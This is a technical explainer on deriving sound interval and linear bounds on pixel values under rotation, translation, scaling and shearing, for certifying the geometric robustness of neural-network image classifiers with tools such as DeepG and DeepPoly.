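# Sound linear bounds on pixel values under rotation, translation and scaling

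## Proving a classifier right on every rotated, shifted or scaled copy of an image

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "7" or "stop sign". Classifiers that do well on ordinary images can change their label when someone rotates the same image by a few degrees, shifts it by a pixel or two, or enlarges it slightly. Geometric robustness verification tries to prove that a classifier returns the right label for a given image under every rotation, shift or scaling in a chosen range. Much of the interest comes from fields where software needs a safety case. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) work on the problem at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

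### The statement that needs a proof

The classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is greyscale and has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network computes a score for each class from these numbers, and the label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the label is right exactly when the margin is above zero.

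A geometric transformation depends on a few numbers, the transformation parameters, written κ. A rotation has one (the angle), a scaling has one (the scale factor), and a shift has two (pixels across and pixels down). The range of interest gives one interval for each parameter, and together these intervals form the parameter box B. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, B is the interval from −30° to 30°; for shifts of up to two pixels in each direction it is a square. If g(κ) is the image that comes out when κ acts on the original, and f_i is the network's score for class i, then certifying the image means proving

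f_c(g(κ)) > f_i(g(κ)) for every κ in B and every class i other than the right class c.

Such a certificate covers one image, one network and one box. It carries no promise about the next photograph of the same object.

In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, the 2019 paper that introduced the DeepG system, Balunović, Baader and colleagues first test the network on 100 randomly transformed versions of an image. If it mislabels any of them, it is not robust on that image. Labeling all 100 correctly does not prove that it is robust, because there are infinitely many angles between any two of those tried, and the network may fail on a narrow range of them.

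### When the list of images is finite

Trying every transformation does work in one setting. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, assume that the transformation program rounds positions to whole pixels, so each pixel of the rotated image copies one pixel of the original. As the angle grows, the position a pixel copies from moves along a circle around the image centre, and the copied pixel changes only when that position crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. Between crossings, the rotated image stays exactly the same.

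So their tool, VeriVis, computes the crossing angles for every pixel, merges them into one sorted list, and runs the classifier once for each entry. For a 299 × 299 image and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, the list has at most 95,496 angles. For rotation, its length grows at most with the square of the number of pixels. The method needs no access to the network's internals, and Pei and colleagues ran it on commercial vision services as well as on ten networks whose weights they had. Across twelve kinds of change, including blurring and brightness as well as geometric changes, it verified about 31.7% of the test images on average. For each of the others, it produced an image on which the system failed.

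Rounding this way makes images look jagged, so most image software uses bilinear interpolation instead, which mixes the four nearest original pixels in proportions that depend on the exact position. Even a tiny change of angle then slightly changes a pixel's value, and the rotated images form a continuum. Balunović and colleagues give this as the reason enumeration cannot be used for their problem, so a proof has to cover all the images together.

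### What a network verifier does

A network verifier takes a trained network and a region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels lie between certain limits, and tries to prove that the network gives every image in the region the same label. It computes limits on the first layer's outputs that hold for every image in the region, uses these to compute limits for the second layer, and so on until it has a lower limit on the margin, which is how far that label's score exceeds the highest other score. If this lower limit is above zero, the verifier returns "proved". Otherwise, many verifiers can only return "undecided", because the true smallest margin may still be positive. The limits get looser with each layer, and they start out looser when the region is bigger, so a region that is too large yields no proof even if the network is robust.

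*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh et al., 2019) uses a toy network to show why bounds computed from ranges alone can be loose. The network has two input pixels, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. The network then replaces negative results with zero and adds the two numbers. Using only these ranges, the upper bound on the total is 4. The total never exceeds 2, because the sum and the difference cannot both be large. The paper's verifier, DeepPoly, keeps a linear relation between each neuron and the neurons before it, and gets a bound of 3. At the output, the ranges of the two class scores overlap (1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2), so the ranges alone cannot settle which class scores higher. DeepPoly subtracts the two linear expressions, which cancels a term they share and leaves a difference of at least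 1, so the first class always scores higher.

A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the statement is true for every input in the region. More generally, a bound is sound if it holds for every parameter in the box, not just those tested. A verifier is complete if it also proves every true statement, so a failure to prove one means a counterexample exists. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as the absence of false alarms. According to another survey, *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), complete verification is NP-complete, so its worst-case running time grows very quickly with network size. Incomplete methods that scale better tend to give loose bounds. When such a method fails to prove robustness, either the network is not robust there or the method was too coarse, and the failure alone does not show which.

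The field treats unsoundness as a far worse fault than failing to reach an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring at the yearly contest for verification programs: 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds of the DeepPoly kind with a search that divides hard cases into easier ones. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, and Ladner and colleagues note that inputs extremely close to a decision boundary can change sides as a result.

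Rotated images introduce a second source of looseness, before the network is analysed. The exact set of transformed images is curved, and no current verifier accepts it as input, so one has to enclose it in a simpler region that also contains images no rotation produces. A complete verifier does not remove this looseness, because its definite answer is about the region, and a counterexample it finds may be one of the extra images.

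### Why equal noise on every pixel is a poor description

Most verification research has studied a ball around the image, in which each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. This region suits sensor noise or slight tampering. A large enough ε would also cover the rotated images, but the ball would then include many images that are not rotations of the original.

Covering every transformed copy of an image with one ε-ball, which lets each pixel change by up to ε, works badly at edges. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow a single pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera turns sideways by up to 10 degrees. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey as parts of the sign pass through it. If a pixel changes from 0 to 1, the ball needs ε = 1, and a ball of that size contains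 every possible image, including pictures of other signs. No useful classifier gives all of them the same label. Yet most pixels in the sign's plain background hardly change during the turn.

Giving each pixel its own limits is better. An interval bound is a constant lower limit and a constant upper limit on one pixel's value over the whole box, so a background pixel can have a narrow interval while an edge pixel has a wide one. Interval bounds take little compute, and verifiers can pass them through the layers quickly. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) relies on this speed to cut the parameter range into a very large number of small parts. But *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) observes that even a small transformation can produce a wide interval. The intervals are also independent of each other, although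 in a real rotation one angle fixes every pixel's value. The interval region therefore contains images in which one edge pixel has its value for 0° and its neighbour has its value for 10°. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could take only two values, there would be 2^784 combinations, and hardly any of them would look like a rotated digit.

### Linear bounds

A linear bound keeps the connection with the parameters. For each pixel it consists of a lower and an upper limit of the form

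w_l·κ + b_l ≤ p(κ) ≤ w_u·κ + b_u for every κ in B,

where p(κ) is the pixel's value in the transformed image. The weights w_l and w_u hold one number for each parameter, the dot means multiplying them with the parameters and adding up, and b_l and b_u are constants. With one parameter the limits are two straight lines, with the curve of the pixel's value between them. With two they are planes. An interval bound is the special case in which all the weights are zero.

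Balunović and colleagues give an example for one pixel of an MNIST digit and angles φ from 0 to π/4 (45 degrees, in radians). Their sound lower limit is 0.97 − 0.9φ. The pixel's value is 0.44 at φ = 0.7, so a constant lower limit for the whole range could be at most 0.44. The linear limit is 0.97 at φ = 0, where the pixel is almost white. Because the limits of all 784 pixels depend on the same φ, fixing the angle narrows all of them at once, which a verifier can use when it computes the margin.

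The gap is the area between the lower and upper limits over the box, or the volume when there are several parameters. A smaller gap means tighter limits and fewer impossible images in the region. With straight-line limits, the gap can be zero only if the pixel's value is itself a straight line in κ, which it generally is not under rotation.

What matters in the end is how many images the verifier can prove. The certified rate is the share of test images for which it proves the right label over the whole parameter box. Balunović and colleagues compared interval and linear bounds using the same networks, the same verifier (DeepPoly) and the same division of the parameter range:

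| Images and transformation | Certified with interval bounds | Certified with linear bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, rotation up to ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to ±2 pixels both ways | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), rotation up to ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |

The improvement comes from the pixel bounds, since nothing else differs between the columns. For shifts, random testing found a wrong label for 1.0% of the images and the linear bounds certified 77.0%, so nobody knows whether any shift would cause a wrong label for the remaining 22% or so. The certified rate is a lower limit on the share of images where the network is robust, and testing gives an upper limit.

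Certified rates from different papers are not always directly comparable. Balunović and colleagues exclude images that the network gets wrong without any transformation, while Cohen and colleagues count all the test images. The 87.8% in the first row is 86 of 98 images, which would be 86% if all 100 test images were counted. The size of the box affects the rate far more. For the sideways camera turns of Durand and colleagues, the rate on MNIST falls from 76% for a range of 1 degree to 25% for 5 degrees and zero for 10. Some of that fall surely comes from real mistakes by the network at larger angles, and some comes from bounds that fit worse over a wider range, but the percentages do not separate the two.

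### How to obtain a sound linear bound

DeepG and the methods that followed it sample some parameter values in the box and compute the pixel's value at each. They then fit the line that lies below all these points while staying as close to them as possible, and fit the upper line the same way from above. The lower line isn't guaranteed to hold between the samples, where the pixel's value may dip below it.

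The program therefore lowers the line to make it sound. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change, to bound how far the pixel's value can fall below the line anywhere in the box, and lowers the line by that amount. Where the curve bends too much for one line to fit well, the program divides the box into splits, each with its own lines and its own run of the network verifier. If the verifier succeeds on every split, the certificate holds for the whole box. Singh and colleagues had already used splitting with interval bounds in the first proofs of robustness to rotation with interpolation. Splitting remains the most direct way to tighten the bounds, though it takes more computing time.

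The samples affect only how tight the final bound is. If the sampled angles give a poor line, the correction has to move it further, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Cohen and colleagues remark that one could in principle skip the fitting, since the correction would turn any starting line into a valid bound. In their experiments, fitting improved precision significantly, but using more than about ten samples brought no major further gain, even for a range as wide as 6 degrees.

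## How one pixel's value changes with the transformation

How closely a straight line can follow a pixel depends on the shape of its pixel curve, the graph of p(κ) over the parameter box (a surface when there are several parameters). Image software computes p(κ) in three steps, which Balunović and colleagues combine into one formula:

p(κ) = α · I(T⁻¹(x, y)) + β.

Here (x, y) is the pixel's position in the transformed image, and T is the geometric transformation with parameters κ. The software first finds the point in the original image that T maps to (x, y), then interpolates the image's value at that point with the function I, and finally adjusts contrast with α and brightness with β.

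### Where the pixel comes from

For each pixel of the new image, the software computes the preimage, the point in the original from which the pixel takes its value. If it instead moved every original pixel to its new place, most would land between pixel centres, and some pixels of the new image would receive no value.

The formulas are short if x and y are measured in pixels from the image centre, with x increasing to the right and y increasing upwards. In a 28 × 28 image, the x and y coordinates of the pixel centres are then ±0.5, ±1.5 and so on up to ±13.5.

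| Transformation | Preimage of the pixel at (x, y) |
| --- | --- |
| Rotation by the angle φ, anticlockwise | (x cos φ + y sin φ, −x sin φ + y cos φ) |
| Translation by a to the right and b up | (x − a, y − b) |
| Scaling by the factor λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shearing by the factor m | (x − m·y, y) |

Shearing slides each row sideways in proportion to its height, so an upright rectangle becomes a parallelogram. Cohen and colleagues write the scale factor as λ, as in the table, while *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* writes it as 1 + λ, so "scaling of 5%" there means λ between −0.05 and 0.05. To combine several transformations, the software applies their inverses in reverse order and interpolates once, at the end.

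Balunović and colleagues work through the example of the pixel at (2.5, 0.5) in an MNIST digit rotated clockwise by 45 degrees (φ = −45°). (They place pixel centres two units apart, so their coordinates for it are (5, 1).) The rotation formula gives the preimage (1.41, 2.12), which isn't the centre of any pixel.

### Interpolating between four pixels

The point (1.41, 2.12) lies in the square between four neighbouring pixel centres, its interpolation region. Let p00, p10, p01 and p11 be the values of the lower left, lower right, upper left and upper right pixels. Let s and t say how far the preimage lies to the right of the lower left pixel and how far above it, each between 0 and 1. Bilinear interpolation gives

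I = p00(1 − s)(1 − t) + p10·s(1 − t) + p01(1 − s)t + p11·s·t.

In the example s = 0.91 and t = 0.62, so the upper right pixel gets a weight of 0.57, the lower right 0.35, the upper left 0.05 and the lower left 0.03. The result is about 0.30, a dark grey. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so an interpolated value always lies between the lowest and highest of the four pixel values.

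Small errors in these formulas matter because a certificate covers only the function that the verifier analysed. If the verifier's formula doesn't match the software that rotates the images, the proof covers different images from the ones the network receives. In April 2026 Durand and colleagues corrected their published formula for a camera that rolls, which had left out the position of the image centre. They also corrected code that omitted one of the pixel terms in the bilinear formula.

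### Bends inside a region, kinks at its border

Multiplying out the bilinear formula shows its shape better:

I = p00 + (p10 − p00)s + (p01 − p00)t + (p00 − p10 − p01 + p11)·s·t.

The last term is a product of the two coordinates, so I is not linear even within one region. Its coefficient is zero if the four values lie on a plane, as in a uniform background or an even ramp from dark to light. The coefficient is largest in magnitude, at ±2, when the four pixels form a checkerboard. With p00 = p11 = 0 and p10 = p01 = 1, a preimage moving diagonally from the lower left pixel to the upper right one has s = t, and the value is 2s − 2s², which rises from 0 to 0.5 halfway across and falls back to 0.

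How much the pixel curve bends depends on the transformation. A horizontal shift or a shear changes only s, at a constant rate, so the curve is a straight line as long as the preimage stays in one region. If the image can shift both horizontally and vertically, s and t vary independently, and the pixel value forms a saddle surface over the two shift parameters. Rotation bends the curve even where the product term vanishes, because s and t depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. Under scaling, s and t depend on 1/λ, which is also nonlinear in λ, though only slightly for scale factors near 1.

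The contrast factor α multiplies the interpolated value, so it adds another product when contrast varies together with an angle or a shift. With contrast between −5% and +5% and brightness between −0.01 and +0.01, a pixel of value 0.8 can range from 0.75 to 0.85, while a black pixel moves by only 0.01 either way. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* also clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which puts a kink in the curve wherever a bright pixel reaches pure white.

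The more common kinks come from the interpolation. Within a region, the derivatives of I are

∂I/∂s = (1 − t)(p10 − p00) + t(p11 − p01),
∂I/∂t = (1 − s)(p01 − p00) + s(p11 − p10).

The first is a weighted average of two brightness differences between horizontal neighbours, one along the bottom of the region and one along the top. The second does the same for vertical neighbours. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so neither derivative can exceed 1 in size.

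When the preimage crosses a vertical border into the region on the right, the horizontal derivative switches to a new pair of differences and generally jumps. The vertical derivative doesn't jump, because on the border both regions use the same two pixels for it, and the value itself never jumps. Batten and colleagues handle the missing derivative at the borders by computing the range of derivatives separately in each region the preimage can reach and then combining the ranges. This gives the Lipschitz constant that their soundness correction needs.

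The worst simple case is a white stroke one pixel wide on a black background. As the image shifts sideways from one pixel left to one pixel right, the value of a pixel in the middle of the stroke rises from 0 to 1 with slope 1, then falls back to 0 with slope −1. The best lower line is constant at 0. The upper line must be at least 1 at the peak, and no tilted line leaves a smaller gap than a constant line at 1. So for this pixel a linear bound is no tighter than an interval bound. If the range is split at the peak, the curve is a straight line on each half, so the gap is zero.

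### How fast the preimage moves

The slope of the pixel curve is the product of two things: how quickly the original image changes from place to place, and how quickly the preimage moves through it. By the chain rule, with contrast and brightness left alone,

dp/dκ = ∂I/∂s · (horizontal speed of the preimage) + ∂I/∂t · (vertical speed of the preimage).

For a rotation, the derivative of the preimage (u, v) with respect to φ is (v, −u). This vector has the same length as (u, v) and is perpendicular to it, so the preimage moves along a circle at r pixels per radian, where r is the pixel's distance from the image centre. Under translation, every preimage moves one pixel per pixel of shift. For scaling, the derivative with respect to λ is −(x, y)/λ², so the preimage moves straight towards the centre at a speed of r/λ² as λ grows. Under shearing, it moves horizontally by |y| pixels per unit of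 m.

The corner pixel of a 28 × 28 image lies at r = 13.5 × √2, or about 19, which makes the speeds easy to compare:

| Transformation | Speed of the preimage | Travel of the corner pixel's preimage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | r per radian | a third of a pixel per degree, 2 pixels in 6° |
| Translation | 1 per pixel of shift | 1 pixel per pixel |
| Scaling | r/λ² per unit of λ | about 0.19 pixels per 1%, near λ = 1 |
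| Shearing | \|y\| per unit of m | about 0.14 pixels per 1% |

Over a rotation range from −30° to 30°, the same preimage moves 20 pixels. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, every preimage in the image can reach 16 interpolation regions, with 25 pixels at their corners. A single interval that bounds the pixel's value over all these shifts must therefore run from the darkest of the 25 pixels to the brightest, which near a digit usually means from black to white.

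The preimage also moves faster at higher resolution. In a 224 × 224 image, a common input size for larger classifiers, the corner preimage moves about 2.8 pixels per degree, roughly as far as in an 8° turn of an MNIST digit. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph tend to be more alike, which partly offsets the faster movement. But a sharp edge stays sharp at any resolution, and the preimage reaches it after a smaller turn.

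The pixel at (2.5, 0.5) in the digit used by Balunović and colleagues illustrates both factors. It is 2.55 pixels from the centre, so its preimage moves at a constant 2.55 pixels per radian. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The value falls at an average rate of 0.25 per radian between 0.2 and 0.4, and 1.75 per radian between 0.5 and 0.7. Since the preimage's speed is constant, the difference must come from the picture. The preimage crosses a region border at around 0.4 radians and then runs down the side of a pen stroke, where the brightness drops by about 0.7 per pixel along its path.

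### Which pixels are hardest to bound

How hard a pixel is to bound depends on the image content around its preimage as well as its distance from the centre. The corner of an MNIST image has the fastest-moving preimage under rotation, but the corner and everything near it are black, so the pixel's value stays at zero and the bounds are exact. The direction of an edge also matters. Rotation moves preimages along circles around the centre, so an edge that follows such a circle barely changes any pixel, while an edge that points away from the centre changes many. Scaling has the opposite effect because it moves preimages along lines through the centre.

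Pixels are hard to bound when they lie far from the center and their preimages cross several strong edges within the range. Each edge crossed adds a steep stretch to the pixel's curve, and each stroke crossed completely adds a peak or a dip that a single line can't follow. Batten and colleagues observe that pixel curves get more complicated as the transformation grows. They saw this most clearly for scaling, where a two-line bound improved most on a single line at a magnification of about 1.25 and improved less beyond it.

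The difficulty is spread more unevenly in some images than in others. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* reports the widths of the pixel intervals for its rotation experiments. On MNIST, where each part of the range covers 0.25°, the average interval is 0.010 wide and the widest is 0.124, about twelve times the average. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the parts are far smaller, the widest is only about three times the average. This difference is to be expected, because most of an MNIST image is empty and nearly all the change happens along the strokes, whereas a photograph has some texture almost everywhere. The widths are for interval bounds, but the steep slopes that widen them also make it harder to prove a linear bound sound.

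### At the edge of the image

Some preimages fall outside the original image. At a rotation of 10 degrees this happens to about 7% of the pixels in a square image, and at 30 degrees to about 15%, mostly near the corners. The software has to assign these pixels a value. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) sets every pixel outside the image to 0, and so does DeepG.

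Black padding adds an edge that was not in the photograph. Between the outermost row of real pixels and the first row of padding is another interpolation region, where the brightness falls from the real value to 0. If the photograph has a bright sky at the top, this drop is nearly as steep as an edge can be, and it is where rotation and scaling move preimages fastest. The pixels along the border are then among the hardest in the image to bound, because of the padding rather than the photograph's content.

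Other ways of filling the pixels outside the image need no new mathematics. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* describes how to add enough rows and columns to the original image to contain every preimage, fill them in any way, run the usual computation and crop the result. Durand and colleagues compared five fillings on CIFAR-10 for a camera that turns sideways (yaw). "Replicate" repeats the outermost pixels, "reflect" mirrors the image at its border, and "wrap" continues with pixels from the opposite side. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

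| Range of yaw angles | Black | Grey | Replicate | Reflect | Wrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° to 2.5° | 34 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| 0° to 5° | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

For the smaller range, the two fillings that continue the picture smoothly do 8 points better than black. Wrapping does barely better than black, which fits the idea that edges cause the worse results, since the left and right sides of a photograph seldom match. At 5 degrees the differences are one or two images in a hundred, too few to mean much. On traffic signs, reflecting the image made no difference, because the verifier certified none of the images with either filling.

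Durand and colleagues attribute the gain to the network, which encounters stark borders that its training images didn't have. Looser bounds along the artificial edge could also explain the gain, and the certified rates don't show which explanation is right. Neither kind of filling matches what a real camera would record, since a camera that turns sees more of the actual scene. A certificate with reflect padding therefore still applies to an image-editing operation.

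Vignetting, which blackens everything outside a circle around the image centre, also keeps padding out under rotation, because a rotation maps the circle onto itself. Fischer and colleagues use it in a different kind of defence, where the classifier takes a majority vote over randomly rotated copies and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Their method has to account for interpolation error, since rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by −10 degrees returns a slightly blurred copy. They measure this error as the distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle. On CIFAR-10 the largest error they observed was 0.77 with vignetting and 4.64 without. On MNIST it was 0.39 either way, because the corners of the digit images are already black.

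Vignetting barely helped DeepG on MNIST and hurt it on CIFAR-10, in tests on 100 images from each dataset. On MNIST, the number of certified images rose from 86 to 87, out of 98 that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 65 to 32, out of 74. Training a CIFAR-10 network on vignetted images did not fix this. Of the 78 images that network classified correctly, DeepG certified 63 without the vignette and 23 with it.

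The drop is surprising, since pixels that stay black are the easiest to bound. It probably happens because the circle removes about a fifth of the picture. On MNIST that fifth is empty, but in a photograph it may contain information the network needs to classify the image with a comfortable margin. The network's unfamiliarity with black corners can't be the whole explanation, because training on them didn't help. At least for this network and these rotations, DeepG did better with the artificial edge than without the corners.

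## Bounding each operation in turn

To compute one pixel of a rotated image, software takes the cosine and sine of the angle, multiplies them by the pixel's coordinates and adds the products to get the preimage. It then works out the interpolation weights and takes a weighted average of nearby pixels. The oldest way to bound the result for a whole range of angles is to follow the same steps with ranges in place of numbers. If the output range of each step contains every value that its input ranges allow, the last range contains every value the pixel can take, so the bound is sound without sampling or correction. Rounding errors are also easy to handle. In their network analysis, Singh and colleagues round lower limits down and upper limits up at every operation, so a rounding error can only loosen a bound.

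The cost is precision, because the ranges widen more than they should at many of the steps.

### A ten-degree turn in interval arithmetic

In interval arithmetic, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

Take the pixel at (10, 10) in an image with an odd number of rows and columns, so that pixel centres have whole-number coordinates, and let the angle φ run from 0° to 10°.

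| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cos φ | [0.985, 1] | [0.985, 1] |
| sin φ | [0, 0.174] | [0, 0.174] |
| First coordinate, 10 cos φ + 10 sin φ | [9.85, 11.74] | [10, 11.58] |
| Second coordinate, −10 sin φ + 10 cos φ | [8.11, 10] | [8.11, 10] |

The sine and cosine ranges are exact, and so are their products with 10. The bounds become loose when the terms of the first coordinate are added. The lower limit of 9.85 combines the cosine at 10° with the sine at 0°, and no single angle gives both. The bounds on the second coordinate stay exact because both of its terms fall as the angle grows, so they reach their limits at the same angles.

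The two coordinate ranges form a box of about 1.9 by 1.9 pixels, which adds a much bigger loss. The real preimage moves along a thin arc about 2.5 pixels long, from (10, 10) down to (11.58, 8.11), and most points of the box are far from it. The upper right corner, for instance, pairs the second coordinate at zero rotation with a first coordinate of 11.74, which no angle in the range gives.

The arc passes through three interpolation regions, which have eight pixels at their corners. The box overlaps six regions, which have twelve. The four extra pixels are the one at (12, 10) and three in column 9. The column 9 pixels are included only because the box's lower limit for the first coordinate is 9.85 instead of 10. If the pixel at (12, 10) is white and the other eleven are black, the transformed pixel stays black at every angle from 0° to 10°. But at the upper right corner of the box, bilinear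 interpolation gives the white pixel a weight of 0.74, so any sound upper bound computed from the box must be at least 0.74.

Splitting the rotation into ten ranges of 1° gives ten boxes along the arc, each with sides of about 0.19 pixels. Their combined area is about a tenth of the single box's.

### From a box of preimages to a range of pixel values

Singh and colleagues bound an interpolation that differs slightly from the bilinear one. Their rotation program gives each neighbouring pixel a weight of one minus its distance from the preimage, ignores pixels more than one unit away, and divides the weights by their total. For the preimage (1.41, 2.12) from the earlier MNIST example, this gives weights of about 0.61, 0.37, 0.01 and 0, while the bilinear formula gives 0.57, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.03. The resulting images look much alike, but a certificate for one program does not apply to the other.

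Whichever formula the program uses, a box that overlaps several interpolation regions is harder to bound, because each region averages a different set of four pixels. Singh and colleagues go through every combination of neighbouring rows and columns that the preimage could lie between. For each, they restrict the box to the matching region, where the four pixels are known, and compute a range for the pixel value. The final range is the smallest interval that contains all of these ranges.

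Within a region, the method computes the range twice. The first computation applies interval arithmetic to the weighted sum and keeps the running total between 0 and 1. The second uses the darkest and brightest of the four pixels as limits, since a weighted average can never lie outside the values it averages. Both ranges are sound, so the method can keep only their overlap.

An example with bilinear weights, which are simpler, shows why having both is useful. In it, the preimage lies between 0.1 and 0.2 of the way across a region and between 0.1 and 0.2 of the way up.

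| Values of the four pixels | Weighted sum in interval arithmetic | Darkest to brightest pixel | True range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower left 0, the others 1 | [0.17, 0.40] | [0, 1] | [0.19, 0.36] |
| All four 0.8 | [0.65, 0.97] | [0.8, 0.8] | [0.8, 0.8] |

On a uniform patch, interval arithmetic gives a wide range for a pixel that never changes, because it treats the four weights as if they could all be large at once, although they always add up to 1. At an edge, the darkest and brightest pixels give no useful bounds, while interval arithmetic on the weighted sum gives fairly good ones.

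The same procedure works if the original pixel values are ranges. Singh and colleagues use this to certify images against a little noise followed by a rotation.

### One digit through 110 degrees

Singh and colleagues' test case is an MNIST image of the digit 3. Each pixel may change by up to 0.001, and the image may then be rotated by any angle from −45° to 65°. The classifier is small, with 610 hidden neurons in six layers. Singh and colleagues divide the angle range into splits and can also cut each split into pieces. They compute intervals for every piece and take the smallest box that contains the results for all pieces of a split. The network verifier, DeepPoly, then runs once per split, so cutting a split into more pieces adds no verifier runs.

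| Splits | Pieces per split | Time to bound the pixels | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The middle rows show two kinds of looseness separately. With 10,000 pieces, the limits on each pixel are nearly as tight as constant limits can be over 110 degrees, but the proof still fails because the box treats the pixels as independent. Splitting the range into 220 half-degree parts makes that problem much smaller, but interval arithmetic over a whole half degree still leaves some pixel intervals too wide. Cutting each half degree into 300 pieces narrows them enough for a proof.

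As the pieces shrink, a pixel's interval approaches its true lowest and highest values over the split, so using more pieces can remove almost all the loss from interval arithmetic with modest extra computation. The limits still don't vary with the angle, and making them do so requires either more splits, each with its own verifier run, or a better kind of bound. The whole proof took about eight minutes for one image and a small network.

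### Linear rules for each step

Singh and colleagues mention that the same analysis could use something stronger than intervals. The natural candidate is a polyhedron, a region defined by any number of linear constraints. Balunović and colleagues rule out general polyhedra because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and every pixel adds one. They instead extend DeepPoly, which keeps one lower and one upper linear constraint for each quantity, with rules for the additions and multiplications in geometric transformations.

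Linear constraints remove most of the loss in the preimage. On the range from 0° to 10°, sine and cosine are both concave, so a straight line through the end points lies below each curve and a tangent lies above it. With tangents at 5° and φ in degrees, adding the lines for the first coordinate of the pixel at (10, 10) gives

10 + 0.1585φ ≤ first coordinate ≤ 10.04 + 0.1587φ.

At any given angle the two limits are about 0.04 pixels apart, whereas the interval is 1.89 pixels wide. The limits on the second coordinate are equally tight. Singh and colleagues prove that DeepPoly's rule for weighted sums is exact, meaning that addition introduces no looseness beyond what the earlier constraints already have.

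Multiplication is harder to bound. Let s and t be the coordinates of the preimage within its region, each between 0 and 1. Since s and t are nonnegative, s·t ≥ 0. Since 1 − s and 1 − t are also nonnegative, (1 − s)(1 − t) ≥ 0, which gives s·t ≥ s + t − 1. Since neither s nor t exceeds 1, s·t ≤ s and s·t ≤ t. These are the tightest linear bounds that hold for every pair (s, t) in the region.

Now suppose that the image shifts diagonally by κ, from 0 to 1 pixel, so that s = t = κ. If the upper right pixel is white and the other three are black, the pixel curve is simply κ². There are three ways to enclose it:

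| Bounds on κ² for κ from 0 to 1 | Lower | Upper | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear rule for the product s·t | 0 | κ | 1/2 |
| Best single lines for the whole curve | κ − 1/4 | κ | 1/4 |

The product rule leaves twice the gap of the best lines. It can't produce the line κ − 1/4 because it has to hold for pairs of s and t that never occur in this shift. In terms of s and t, that line is (s + t)/2 − 1/4, which equals 1/4 at s = 1, t = 0, where the product is 0. Keeping both lower limits, 0 and 2κ − 1, would also reduce the gap to 1/4, but DeepPoly allows only one lower constraint per quantity because the number of constraints can otherwise explode as the analysis goes on.

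A pixel value involves several such products, and the looseness of each carries into the next step. The borders between interpolation regions add more looseness. A single formula can cover all the regions if it uses absolute values and maxima, as max(0, 1 − |distance|) does for each weight, but these functions have kinks, and each kink inside the range needs its own straight-line approximation. Cohen and colleagues also attribute the loose bounds in later interval tools to approximating cosine, sine, maximum and absolute value one operator at a time.

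### How much the step-by-step bounds cost

Balunović and colleagues tested whether DeepG's better bounds, which come from fitting lines to the whole pixel curve at once, were worth the extra effort. They extended the interval method beyond rotation and drew 100 random test images from each dataset. Both methods used the same splits and verifier, and the interval method was given enough extra refinement that it took about as long to run as DeepG.

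The low interval rates in the earlier table, including 0.0% for MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels, come from this comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, intervals certified 19.1% of the images for scaling by up to 20%, while DeepG certified 70.8%.

Interval arithmetic computes the preimages of a shift exactly, because each coordinate depends on its own parameter, so the set of preimages is a box. All of the loss behind the zero for shifts therefore comes from the interpolation and from the constant bounds themselves. Matching the running time probably helped the intervals little, because the extra refinement happened inside fixed splits and could at most bring them to the best constant bounds.

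The linear rules did better than intervals in a separate comparison, but they were still a long way behind DeepG:

| Transformation | Intervals | Linear rule for each step | DeepG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift by up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

With no shift, every preimage sits on a pixel centre, where four interpolation regions meet, so even shifts of at most a quarter of a pixel in each direction involve all four. A white pixel surrounded by black ones takes values from 0.56 to 1 over these shifts, and its value as a function of the shift has a kink at the peak.

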